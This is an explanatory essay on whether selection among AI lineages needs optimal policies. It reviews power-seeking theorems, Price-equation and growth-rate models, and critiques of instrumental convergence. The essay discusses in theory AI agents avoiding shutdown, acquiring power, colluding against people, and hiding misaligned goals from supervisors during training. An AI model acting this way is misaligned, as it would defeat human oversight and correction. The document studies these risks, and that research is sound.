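# Does Differential Growth Among AI Systems Require Anything Like Optimal Policies?

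## What do "optimal policy" and "differential growth" mean?

There are two arguments in AI safety that AI systems could come to hold much of the world's computing power, money and influence. The first, about planning, is that staying in operation and gaining resources help with most goals, so an agent that plans well enough will tend to do both. The second, about numbers, is that if some AI systems gather more resources than others, and those resources go toward making more copies of them, then systems of that sort can become the majority without any of them planning well. The first formal results on the planning argument covered agents that follow optimal policies, which roughly means that they never choose worse than they could have. It is less clear how much competence the argument about numbers has to assume, partly because people use its main terms loosely.

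Two hypothetical computer programs do nothing but copy themselves, and both do it badly, crashing often and wasting most of the disk space they occupy. In each cycle, every copy of the first program leaves an average of 1.02 copies for the next cycle, and every copy of the second leaves an average of 1.00. If there are 1,000 copies of each at the start, there are 2,000 of the first and still 1,000 of the second after 35 cycles. After 100 cycles, the first has about 7,200 copies, or 88% of the total. If it had started as 1% of the total, it would have reached half after about 230 cycles and 99% after about 460.

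The first program doesn't have to copy well to outgrow the second. A better design might leave three copies per cycle, far more than either program does. But the first program's copies have to keep whatever feature gives them the extra 2%, and that advantage has to last for hundreds of cycles. There also have to be enough copies at the start that a few unlucky cycles don't wipe them out. Finally, the three-copy design has to remain unwritten, because the first program would lose to it just as the second lost to the first.

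### Policies and rewards

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Comparing policies requires a reward, which is a number that measures how good each situation is, and a way of adding rewards up over time. Suppose a program can start by taking a job that pays one credit an hour from then on, spending an unpaid hour preparing for a job that then pays two credits an hour, or switching itself off and earning nothing. If each hour of delay reduces a credit's value by a tenth, the simple job is worth 9 credits in total, the better job 16.2, and switching off 0. Preparing first is the optimal policy because no other policy earns more total reward.

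A policy is optimal only for a particular reward and discount. If each hour of delay instead reduces a credit's value by 60%, the simple job is worth 0.67 credits and the better one 0.53, so preparing first is no longer optimal.

A near-optimal policy is one whose value is within some tolerance, say 5%, of the best possible. A program that usually prepares first but mistakenly takes the simple job one time in twenty earns 15.8 credits on average (at the original discount), about 2% below the best, so it qualifies. A program that always takes the simple job earns 56% of the maximum and does not qualify. A claim that a system is near-optimal should state both the reward and the tolerance.

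In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the terms "policy" and "reward" in this sense, and they model a highly intelligent agent as following an optimal policy. They prove, roughly, that most rewards make it optimal to keep options open. Their theorems apply only to optimal policies, and they concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

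### Growth rates, selection and drift

In the job example, the number of copies of the program that will exist next week depends on what happens to the credits, which the example doesn't specify. If the program's owner spends them on holidays, even an optimal policy produces no growth.

The basic unit of growth is the instance, one running copy of an AI system. A lineage is a group of instances that share inherited features, such as a model family or all the descendants of one prompt. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, instead define an instance as a fixed quantity of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a large deployed model counts as several. By their definition, a system can grow by moving to a bigger machine without starting a second copy. They define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from a few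 months to a year.

The growth rate of a lineage is the average change per generation in the logarithm of its size. The two copying programs have growth rates of ln 1.02 (about 0.0198) and ln 1.00 (0). Differential growth is any difference in this rate between lineages, and the size of the difference is the selection coefficient, *s*, which is about 0.02 here. In Lo and Zhao's model, the lineage with the higher rate eventually outnumbers the other by any given factor, as long as the difference persists.

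We use the logarithm because populations grow by multiplication. Suppose a program leaves 1.5 copies per copy in good cycles and 0.6 in bad ones, where good and bad cycles are equally common and affect every copy at once. Its average is 1.05, higher than the steadier program's 1.02. But one good cycle and one bad cycle together multiply its population by 0.9, so it shrinks by about 5% per cycle while the steadier program's population grows.

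Counting copies can also mislead when generation times differ. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. For AI lineages with release cycles of different lengths, growth per unit of time is the safer measure.

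"Optimal" can therefore mean two different things when copying is involved. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), analyses a lineage whose members each take one of two actions. In every generation the environment favours one action, and only the members that took it reproduce. Suppose the environment favours action A in 70% of generations. An individual maximises its expected offspring by always taking A, but a lineage in which everyone does so dies out the first time the environment favours B. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run takes A 70% of the time and B 30%, and Lo and Zhao call the growth lost by any other mixture "growth regret". A lineage that takes A 60% of the time and one that takes it 50% of the time both have the wrong mixture, but the first still gains on the second by about 0.06 per generation, which is enough to double its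 size relative to the other roughly every eleven generations.

Population shares can also change through chance alone, even when growth rates are equal. This is called drift. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a neutral condition in which no agent had any advantage. Each run began with 20 language-model agents. In each of 25 rounds, the experimenters deleted two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. By the last round, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages remained, and the largest made up 32% of the population, up from 5%. Someone who saw only the final shares might have mistaken the largest lineage for the fittest.

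### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard account of when a population evolves by natural selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, named three principles:

1. Individuals vary in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Fitness is heritable: parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

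Lewontin didn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and noted that cultural transmission would work as well as genes. His conditions for selection don't include scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use and one divides faster, they are still under selection.

Godfrey-Smith loosens the third condition to require only that some trait is heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Inheritance can be inexact, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. He also constructs cases in which variation, inheritance and fitness differences are all present but the population stays the same, for instance because offspring tend to fall back from their parents'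 level by just enough to cancel the gain. The three conditions are therefore a good guide to when change will happen, but they don't guarantee it.

For AI, several things could fill these roles. The most obvious carrier of inheritance is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that a model which copies its own weight file replicates but cannot evolve, because an exact copy contains nothing new. That is right about a single lineage on its own, but exact copying doesn't prevent selection among variants that already exist. If a population contains two different weight files, one can still crowd out the other even if neither ever mutates, as with the two copying programs above.

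Fine-tuned versions, which are copies of a model trained a little further, add the missing variation. Hintze describes, but did not test, a form of reproduction in which a model copies its weights and fine-tunes the copy on a body of text that it inherits and alters. Prompts can also be inherited. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, every agent ran on the same model. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction that an agent receives before its task, and parents passed only that prompt to their offspring.

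Differences in propagation can come from human choices. When a company retires one model and gives another ten times the servers, it sets their growth rates. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing resource that people allocate to its descendants, whatever their reasons. Godfrey-Smith likewise considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant. Who does the choosing matters a good deal for forecasting, though. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from open competition.

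Inheritance looks like the least secure of the three conditions. Harris expects that an AI that designs its successor may produce something with little in common with it after a single generation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which applies Lewontin's conditions to AI at length, considers inheritance easy to satisfy because even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier architectures and datasets and so retains some likeness. That may not meet Godfrey-Smith's comparative standard, under which a new model must resemble its own predecessor more than it resembles a competitor's. If every developer draws on the same architectures and data, a new model need not do so, and the likeness between models would not be inheritance in the sense that selection requires.

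### Four ways to read the question

Someone who asks whether differential growth requires "anything like optimal policies" might be asking whether the winning systems must be optimal. The copying programs show that they don't have to be. The 1.02 program wins against its actual rival, and the three-copy design has no effect until somebody builds it.

A more careful version of the question is whether the winners must be near-optimal. The answer depends mostly on what they are compared with. The 1.02 program is far from optimal compared with the three-copy design, but it still takes over. Selection might eventually produce near-optimal systems, given enough time and a steady supply of better variants, but near-optimality would then be a result of the process, not a requirement for it to start.

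The worry may instead be that only goal-directed systems could come to dominate. Here, a system is goal-directed if its choices would change to suit a different goal. This is close to what *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) means by "retargetable", a property that lets the power-seeking results extend beyond optimal agents. Selection does not obviously require goal-directedness. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt, and gave them no feedback or memory, so the agents had no way to aim at survival. They did aim to answer arithmetic problems, so a system can have goals that don't include growth. Hendrycks, and Lo and Zhao, both say that their arguments require no intention to reproduce.

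On the weakest reading, the winners need only be better at growing than their rivals. This is close to true by definition, so it doesn't help much in predicting which systems will win. To conclude that the world will fill with AI systems that acquire resources, one also has to show that acquiring resources raises a lineage's growth rate. Competence could matter again here. If operators notice and delete every system that grabs computing power clumsily, then clumsy acquisition lowers the growth rate, and only skilful acquisition would spread.

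Sceptics of the planning argument often point out that real AI systems do not follow optimal policies. The choice between these readings determines whether that objection also counts against the selection argument. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the planning argument depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation go together, whereas selection is a proven mechanism that works in computers as well as in living things. He does not endorse the selection argument, however. *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Friederich, is a long critique of Hendrycks. If being better than one's rivals is enough, doubts about optimality do not weaken the selection argument, and its critics must instead challenge inheritance, the link between resources and copying, or the assumption that humans will lose control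 of which systems get more computers. If acquiring resources benefits only near-optimal planners, the same doubts count against both arguments.

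## What do the power-seeking theorems require of an agent?

The fact that real AI systems do not follow optimal policies is a weaker objection to the planning argument than it may seem. In 2022 and 2023, researchers proved results similar to the first theorems for agents that fall slightly short of optimal, agents that settle for a good enough outcome, and even procedures that have no goals. Instead of optimality, these results require assumptions about the range of goals an agent might have and how its choices depend on them.

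### Optimal agents and "most" rewards

Suppose a program can settle permanently into any of three jobs or switch itself off for good. Each of these four outcomes has a reward per hour between 0 and 1. Being off has a reward too, because the theorems cover all possible goals, including being off. The program doesn't discount the future, so only its long-run average reward matters, and the optimal policy is to choose the outcome with the highest reward.

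If we draw the four rewards independently from the same uniform distribution, each outcome has a one in four chance of being the best. Three of the outcomes are jobs, which the program can reach only if it avoids switching off. So three times in four, the program has to stay on to reach the best outcome, even if it has no survival instinct.

Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states in which the agent's current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. They measure how much control a state gives an agent by a quantity they call POWER. To calculate it, one takes a range of possible reward functions, works out the most reward that an optimal agent could collect from that state onwards under each of them, and averages the results. For a state x,

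POWER(x, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(x, γ) − R(x)]

Here γ is the discount factor (0.9 if each hour of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth), V* is the best achievable total reward, R(x) is the reward for being in x now, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(x) because the agent receives it whatever it does next. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the fraction in front turns it into an average per step.

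With independent uniform rewards, the highest of k draws averages k/(k + 1). An agent in the off state is stuck with a single draw, so that state has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which all three jobs are still open has a POWER of 3/4. An action seeks power, in this sense, if it leads to states with more POWER than the alternative does.

The average depends on which reward functions it includes. If all of them rewarded only being off, the off state would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by counting permutations. Any four different rewards, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Six of these give the highest reward to being off, and the other 18 give it to a job. In the theorems, "most" reward functions means that a count of this kind favours the action whatever rewards one starts with.

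The proof pairs reward functions. If a reward function makes switching off the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for the first job makes that job the best choice instead. Every reward function that favours shutdown is therefore paired with one that favours staying on, so at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. The swap works because relabelling some states turns the options that follow shutdown into part of the options that follow staying on.

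The same argument applies to any single state that we pick in advance, not just shutdown. By the same count, an optimal agent that doesn't discount the future tends not to end up in the first job either. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room, which will tend not to idle forever on one particular spot but may well pass over it. Shutdown differs from that spot only because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that will end up elsewhere must never enter it.

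The discount factor also matters. Suppose the program has to wait an hour before it can start any of the three jobs. A program that maximizes only the next hour's reward will compare the reward for waiting with the reward for being off, and either is equally likely to be higher. The chance that it stays on falls from three in four to one in two.

The most important limit for the selection argument is that these theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They add that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some permutations are likelier than others in practice, and the count does not account for this.

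### When seeking power is a detour

Optimal agents don't always tend to seek POWER, even though POWER measures the ability to collect reward. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two thirds.

A one-way row of three rooms produces these numbers. The agent can stay in any room for good or move on to the next, and it chooses to start in room one or room two. Starting in room one gives more POWER because all three rooms remain available. But it is the better start only if room one has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the agent reaches the best room one step later than it could have. POWER is an average, so a large benefit in a third of cases outweighs a tiny loss in the rest.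 Counting the reward functions that favor each start does not measure the size of the benefit.

POWER can also exaggerate what a limited agent can do. One of the policies open to a lottery player picks the winning number, but it would be odd to say that the player has the power to win. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomically large number of actions. If the agent goes left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. If it goes right, there are three outcomes, but two of them can each be reached by only one specific action, and all the other actions lead to the third. With uniform rewards, going right gives a POWER of 3/4 and going left gives 2/3. But an agent that explores by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so going right is worth only 1/2 to it.

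They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the policies that an agent would actually find. By this measure, the ignorant agent seeks power by going left and the fully informed one by going right. An agent with limited competence still has an incentive to gain power here, but a different action gains it.

### Near-optimal agents

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes optimality slightly. He calls a policy ε-optimal if its average reward per step, with later steps discounted, is never more than ε below the best possible. He proves that if one action leads to more POWER than another and is more likely to be optimal, then both comparisons still hold for ε-optimal policies at some ε above zero. The theorem doesn't give the size of this ε, and he remarks that it may be extremely small, which makes the result of little practical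 interest.

In the example of the three jobs, switching off is acceptable if its reward is no more than ε below that of the best job, so it becomes acceptable in more cases as the tolerance ε grows.

| Tolerance (ε) | Switching off is acceptable | At least one job is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% of cases | 75% of cases |
| 0.05 | 30% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The last row illustrates another of Turner's results, that with bounded rewards every policy is acceptable at a large enough tolerance. When both choices are acceptable, the agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses between them. A program that switches off whenever that is acceptable would do so in more than half of cases once the tolerance passes about 0.25. Turner notes more generally that his theorem concerns whether an acceptable power-seeking policy exists, and that a tie-breaking rule could lead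 the agent to follow a different policy.

### Choices that respond to a parameter

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a goal, and makes a choice. Let A be one set of outcomes and B another, usually larger. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If there are n such rearrangements, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

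Their simplest example is a chooser that takes a whole number from 1 to 6. It picks A if the number is 1 and B for the other five. Swapping 1 with any of those five numbers turns a choice of A into a choice of B, so the chooser is retargetable in five ways. It has no reward function or model of the world, and anyone could build it from a die, but if A is death and B is survival, it still "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense.

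They contrast it with a "stubborn" chooser, which picks A whatever its parameter is. No rearrangement changes what it does, so it is not retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The stubborn chooser is no less competent than the die. The difference is that its choice doesn't respond to the parameter. (A procedure that picks one of the outcomes at random ignores its parameter too, but it qualifies trivially, since it favours the larger set at every setting.)

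More familiar agents fall between the die and the optimal planner. Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a cherry, with an apple or dead, and these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in one of the six possible orders.

- An agent that picks the best outcome survives in four of the six.
- An agent that picks the *worst* outcome also survives in four.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses at random but gives exponentially more weight to better outcomes, survives with a probability of at least 0.99 in four orders and below 0.01 in two.
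- A satisficer, which picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3, always survives in two orders and has even odds in the other four.

Averaged over the six orders, all four agents survive exactly two-thirds of the time. They differ greatly in how well they pursue their goals, but none favours death, cherries or apples except because of the value assigned to it. Since only one of the three outcomes is death, this neutrality makes the agents tend to survive. A habit of breaking ties in favour of switching off would violate the neutrality, which is why it could make the near-optimal result fail.

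Competence matters again when an agent has to learn how to reach its outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, can't learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they consider, which reward collecting items such as keys and swords, so changing the reward can't retarget it to the rest of the temple. A better explorer might stay for the key in the first room if keys are worth more than swords, and leave to fetch a sword if the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable. The agent must be able to reach the outcomes that its goal might call for, but it doesn't have to be optimal.

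The conclusion about survival also requires the parameter to redirect the agent's choice among final outcomes, not just its choice of moves. The player's first move can be up, down, left, right or jump, and a procedure that is retargetable over these moves will tend to pick something other than down. If every move except down is fatal, the player will tend to die.

### Goals that fit the training record

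Developers train systems to make some goals more likely than others, which a count over all possible goals ignores. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals consistent with the agent's training. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training, and they represent that goal as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

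Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the training levels always had a coin at the far end. An agent that ran to the end of every training level could have the goal of reaching the coin or of reaching the end. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states it never saw in training. They assume that it can't get back to any training state from there. Rearranging the rewards of the unseen states therefore doesn't change how well a goal fits the training record. If a compatible goal makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can visit repeatedly gives another compatible goal, under which shutdown is no longer optimal. If n states can play this role, at least n out of every n + 1 compatible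 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With three such states, the share is at least three quarters, as in the jobs example, and with nine it is at least 90%.

A state can play this role only if the agent's visits to it, after discounting, add up to more than one. If the agent can reach the state one step later than shutdown and then stay there, the discount factor must be above 0.5. If reaching the state takes ten steps longer than reaching shutdown, the discount factor must be above about 0.84. More patient agents therefore have more reasons to avoid shutdown.

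Other assumptions also contribute to this result. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but receives the reward for any other state each time it visits. Rewards can't be negative, which rules out an agent that would shut down to stop its losses. The theorem doesn't assume that the agent optimises its training reward, but it still assumes that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally.

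The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. In CoinRun, the two candidate goals concern coins and the ends of levels, and both features carry over from old levels to new ones. A learned goal probably doesn't assign an unrelated reward to each unseen state. If an agent learned in training to dislike resisting its operators, that dislike could carry over too, and swapping rewards among the new states would no longer give equally likely goals. Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and ask for further work on how likely they are to hold.

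| Result | What it dropped | What it still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Any particular goal | Optimal policies; a finite environment that the agent can fully observe; more options on one side |
| Turner | Exact optimality | A small enough tolerance, of unknown size; the same kind of environment |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Optimality, and the need for a reward | A choice that the parameter can redirect; enough rearrangements that favour the other set of outcomes |
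| Krakovna and Kramar | Pursuit of the training reward; goals that conflict with the training record | Optimal pursuit of a randomly drawn goal; non-negative rewards; patience; no way back to training states |

All four results require a range of goals or parameters, more outcomes on one side than on the other, and a choice that depends on the goal or parameter. In the jobs example, removing any of these removes the tendency. If there were only one job, the program would be equally likely to work or to switch off. If it had one known goal, there would be nothing to count. If it switched off regardless of its goal, the number of jobs would make no difference.

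### When the results predict behaviour

These theorems concern environments with a particular structure that real choices rarely have. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general result. He returns to agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they always choose the option with the best average outcome by their own values, but he assumes almost nothing about those values or the environment. In his sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

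If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger situation extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, has objected that some definitions of power make such claims true but uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents will make sacrifices for power. When the range grows in every direction, any agent that cares about the outcome will accept a small enough risk of something it dislikes to get the larger range.

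Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can settle all of these cases. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost raises the probability of a chosen outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An easily pleased agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, expects a value of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and three at 0, expects 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. We therefore can't say which option an agent is likely to choose without knowing which kind it is.

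Tarsney concludes that the results are most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Agents with almost any goal would prefer to have such power, unless they can expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. We may learn relatively little from the results about a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is risky. The selection argument also describes such a world, although it assumes differences in copying instead of a range of goals.

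The best reply is that we know something about what AI systems will value, and a probability distribution over their goals would let us make a prediction even where the ranking doesn't. This is right in principle, but the distribution has to come from evidence. If we just assume that the four utilities are independent and uniform, the veto and the boost each win half the time. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

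### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Even if an AI system will probably avoid shutdown, it may not do anything terrible. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue things like power even if that meant permanently disempowering humanity. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he expects many of his objections to apply to later versions of the theorem.

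One objection is that the theorem supports a different premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help to explain why people couldn't stop an AI system that was already trying to take over. It doesn't show that a system would try, because POWER is also useful to agents with other goals, such as saving the whales.

Joe Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) could be used to reply to Thorstad. It is about systems that plan in pursuit of *problematic* objectives, and he expects those systems to have incentives to seek power because power is useful for pursuing objectives. This reply accepts Thorstad's point about agents with decent values, so the dispute becomes how often training will produce agents with bad values. Carlsmith concedes that it may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power if developers actively try, which evolution never did with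 humans.

Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last, because designers could change the number of states. They could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose we replace the off state in the jobs example with twelve states in which the agent counts sheep, each with its own independent reward. The best of the fifteen outcomes is then in Dreamland 80% of the time, so most reward functions favour going there. If this would work on real agents, the problem has an easy solution. It might fail, though, because a sophisticated agent would see that the twelve states are much the same, and in that case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

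A defender can answer that we should count only differences an agent might care about, and that the world outside Dreamland contains far more of them. If all twelve states have the same reward, Dreamland is again best only one time in four. I think this answer is reasonable, but it makes the theorem less general because it relies on a view about which differences real agents care about.

Thorstad's most damaging objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a value system that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, without making him much more likely to be a criminal. All the theorems in the table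 rely on rearrangements in some form, so they are all open to this objection.

The best reply is to explain how training could produce the dangerous goals. Krakovna and Kramar partly do this by counting only goals that fit the training record, but they draw at random from that set, and Thorstad would dispute that step. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes a mechanism in which a system with misaligned goals behaves well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the goals that led to it. This reply requires an agent that, unlike the die, can predict its supervisors and plan around them, but the agent need not be optimal.

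Thorstad offers contrary evidence from a language model. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Turner argues in his thesis that an AI system may know what people want and still not act on it, so the model's answer is better evidence of what it knows than of what it would do.

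Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish catastrophic power-seeking, and Turner and colleagues don't claim to have proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. But Thorstad's three objections would apply equally to a perfectly optimal agent, because they concern which goals AI systems will have and what those goals will lead them to do, not how competently the systems pursue those goals.

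Turner's thesis opens with two imagined futures in which humanity loses control. In one, highly intelligent agents learn goals of their own and collude to take resources from people. The theorems were an attempt to understand such agents. In the other, companies fill the world with thousands of narrow machine-learning systems that compete for people's money and attention and are hard to remove. Theorems about what a single agent would choose don't predict which of those systems would spread.

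## What does selection require of the systems it acts on?

To predict which AI systems will spread, we have to count them. Suppose a company runs 100 instances of an AI agent. Eighty are light users that take only the server time their tasks need. The other 20 are heavy users that each take ten extra hours a week, so the average across all 100 is two extra hours. A month later the company has 80 light users and 30 heavy users, perhaps because customers preferred the heavy users' more thorough answers. The average has risen to 2.73 extra hours, although no agent planned the increase.

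### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price found a formula that splits any such change into two parts. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let q be a version's share of the population and w its fitness, meaning the number of instances in the next generation that descend from each instance in this one. If w̄ is the average fitness, the share of the next generation that descends from this version is

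q′ = q × w/w̄

The frugal version has a fitness of 1 and the heavy users 1.5, so the mean fitness, w̄, is 1.1 and the heavy users' share rises from 20% to 27%.

Now let z be the trait that interests us, here the extra hours, and let z′ be its average among a version's descendants, which may not behave exactly as their ancestors did. The change in the population's average, summed over versions, is

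Δz̄ = Σ q′z′ − Σ qz

Adding and subtracting Σ q′z and then regrouping gives

Δz̄ = Σ (q′ − q)z + Σ q′(z′ − z)

The first sum is the change that comes from shifting shares. Because q′ − q equals q(w/w̄ − 1), this sum is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, w/w̄. It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. The second sum is the average change between ancestor and descendant, weighted by the number of descendants. In statistical notation,

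Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)]

In the example, the first term is 0.73 hours and the second is zero. If a software update had cut the new generation of heavy users from ten extra hours to seven, the second term would have been −0.82, and the average would have fallen slightly even though the heavy users had multiplied.

The equation has no term for goals, planning or optimality. The heavy users' fitness could be 1.5 because they schemed to get more servers, because customers liked them, or because an engineer mistyped a number in a configuration file. The systems don't have to copy themselves either. The equation requires only a record of which descendants go with which ancestors, and Frank allows a descendant to have several ancestors. A model trained on the outputs of two older models could count as half a descendant of each.

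The equation is so general because it is an identity, and critics think it is empty for the same reason. Frank quotes a book by Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield that calls it the equivalent of a tautology. Other critics compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity, but argues that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else that changes a population.

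The equation is true of every population, so we can't use it alone to work out which systems will grow. To predict next month's average, the company would need next month's fitnesses, which it would have to get from another source. The equation has no term for optimality, and any difference in growth will shift the shares, whatever its cause. But it might still be true that only good planners achieve such a difference in practice.

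Harris derives the same equation in a review of the biological theory and then takes fitness itself as the trait. If copies are exact, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance of fitness divided by its mean, which is Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the example, it rises from 1.1 to 1.136. It will approach 1.5, the highest fitness in the population, but not exceed it, even if a much better agent would have been easy to build. Harris adds that AI systems that design their own successors would be very far from meeting the theorem's conditions, because each redesign could change so much.

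All this concerns populations of models, not the training of an individual model. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Price equation to model lineages under stated conditions, including that a lineage's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. The paper does not claim that this analysis holds for gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights within a training run.

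### How fast the shares change

Suppose two lineages have P and Q members and grow at constant rates r₁ and r₂ per generation. After t generations,

ln(P/Q) = ln(P₀/Q₀) + (r₁ − r₂)t

where P₀ and Q₀ are the starting numbers. The ratio P/Q is the odds that a randomly chosen instance belongs to the first lineage, and r₁ − r₂ is the selection coefficient, *s*. The log-odds therefore change by *s* in every generation. Cancer researchers use this rule too. In *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy*, they measured how fast different cell lines grew and used the difference to predict how each would fare in competition.

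A share of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, and a share of 99% to +4.6. Growing from 1% to 99% takes 9.2/*s* generations, which is about 920 if *s* is 0.01 and 92 if *s* is 0.1. Starting at 0.01%, a hundred times rarer, adds another 4.6/*s* generations, which makes the takeover only 50% longer.

A lineage's share of the population follows an S-shaped curve. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) gives the usual approximation for weak selection, in which a share *p* grows by *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation. With an *s* of 0.02, a lineage gains 0.02 percentage points per generation when it has 1% of the population and 0.5 points when it has 50%, so someone who watched only the shares could easily overlook the early stages.

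The total population doesn't have to grow. If the company runs out of servers and deletes a tenth of each lineage, the logarithm of each lineage's size falls by the same amount, so the odds don't change. But *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* explains that the rule gives a constant speed only if neither lineage affects the other's growth and crowding doesn't change the difference in their growth rates. If a version sells well only until every customer who likes it has switched, *s* will shrink as its share rises.

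### A coin-flipper that wins

In *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, Brennan and Lo (2012) study individuals whose behaviour they call "mindless" because their choices don't depend on any information. Lo and Zhao built their measure of growth regret on this model.

As before, action a succeeds in 70% of generations and action b in the rest. Each member of a lineage picks a with a probability of f, as if by tossing a weighted coin. If success brings two offspring and failure none, a large lineage multiplies by 2f when a succeeds and by 2(1 − f) when b does. Its growth rate is

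0.7 ln(2f) + 0.3 ln(2(1 − f))

This is highest when f is 0.7. Growth regret is the difference between that best rate and the lineage's own:

0.7 ln(0.7/f) + 0.3 ln(0.3/(1 − f))

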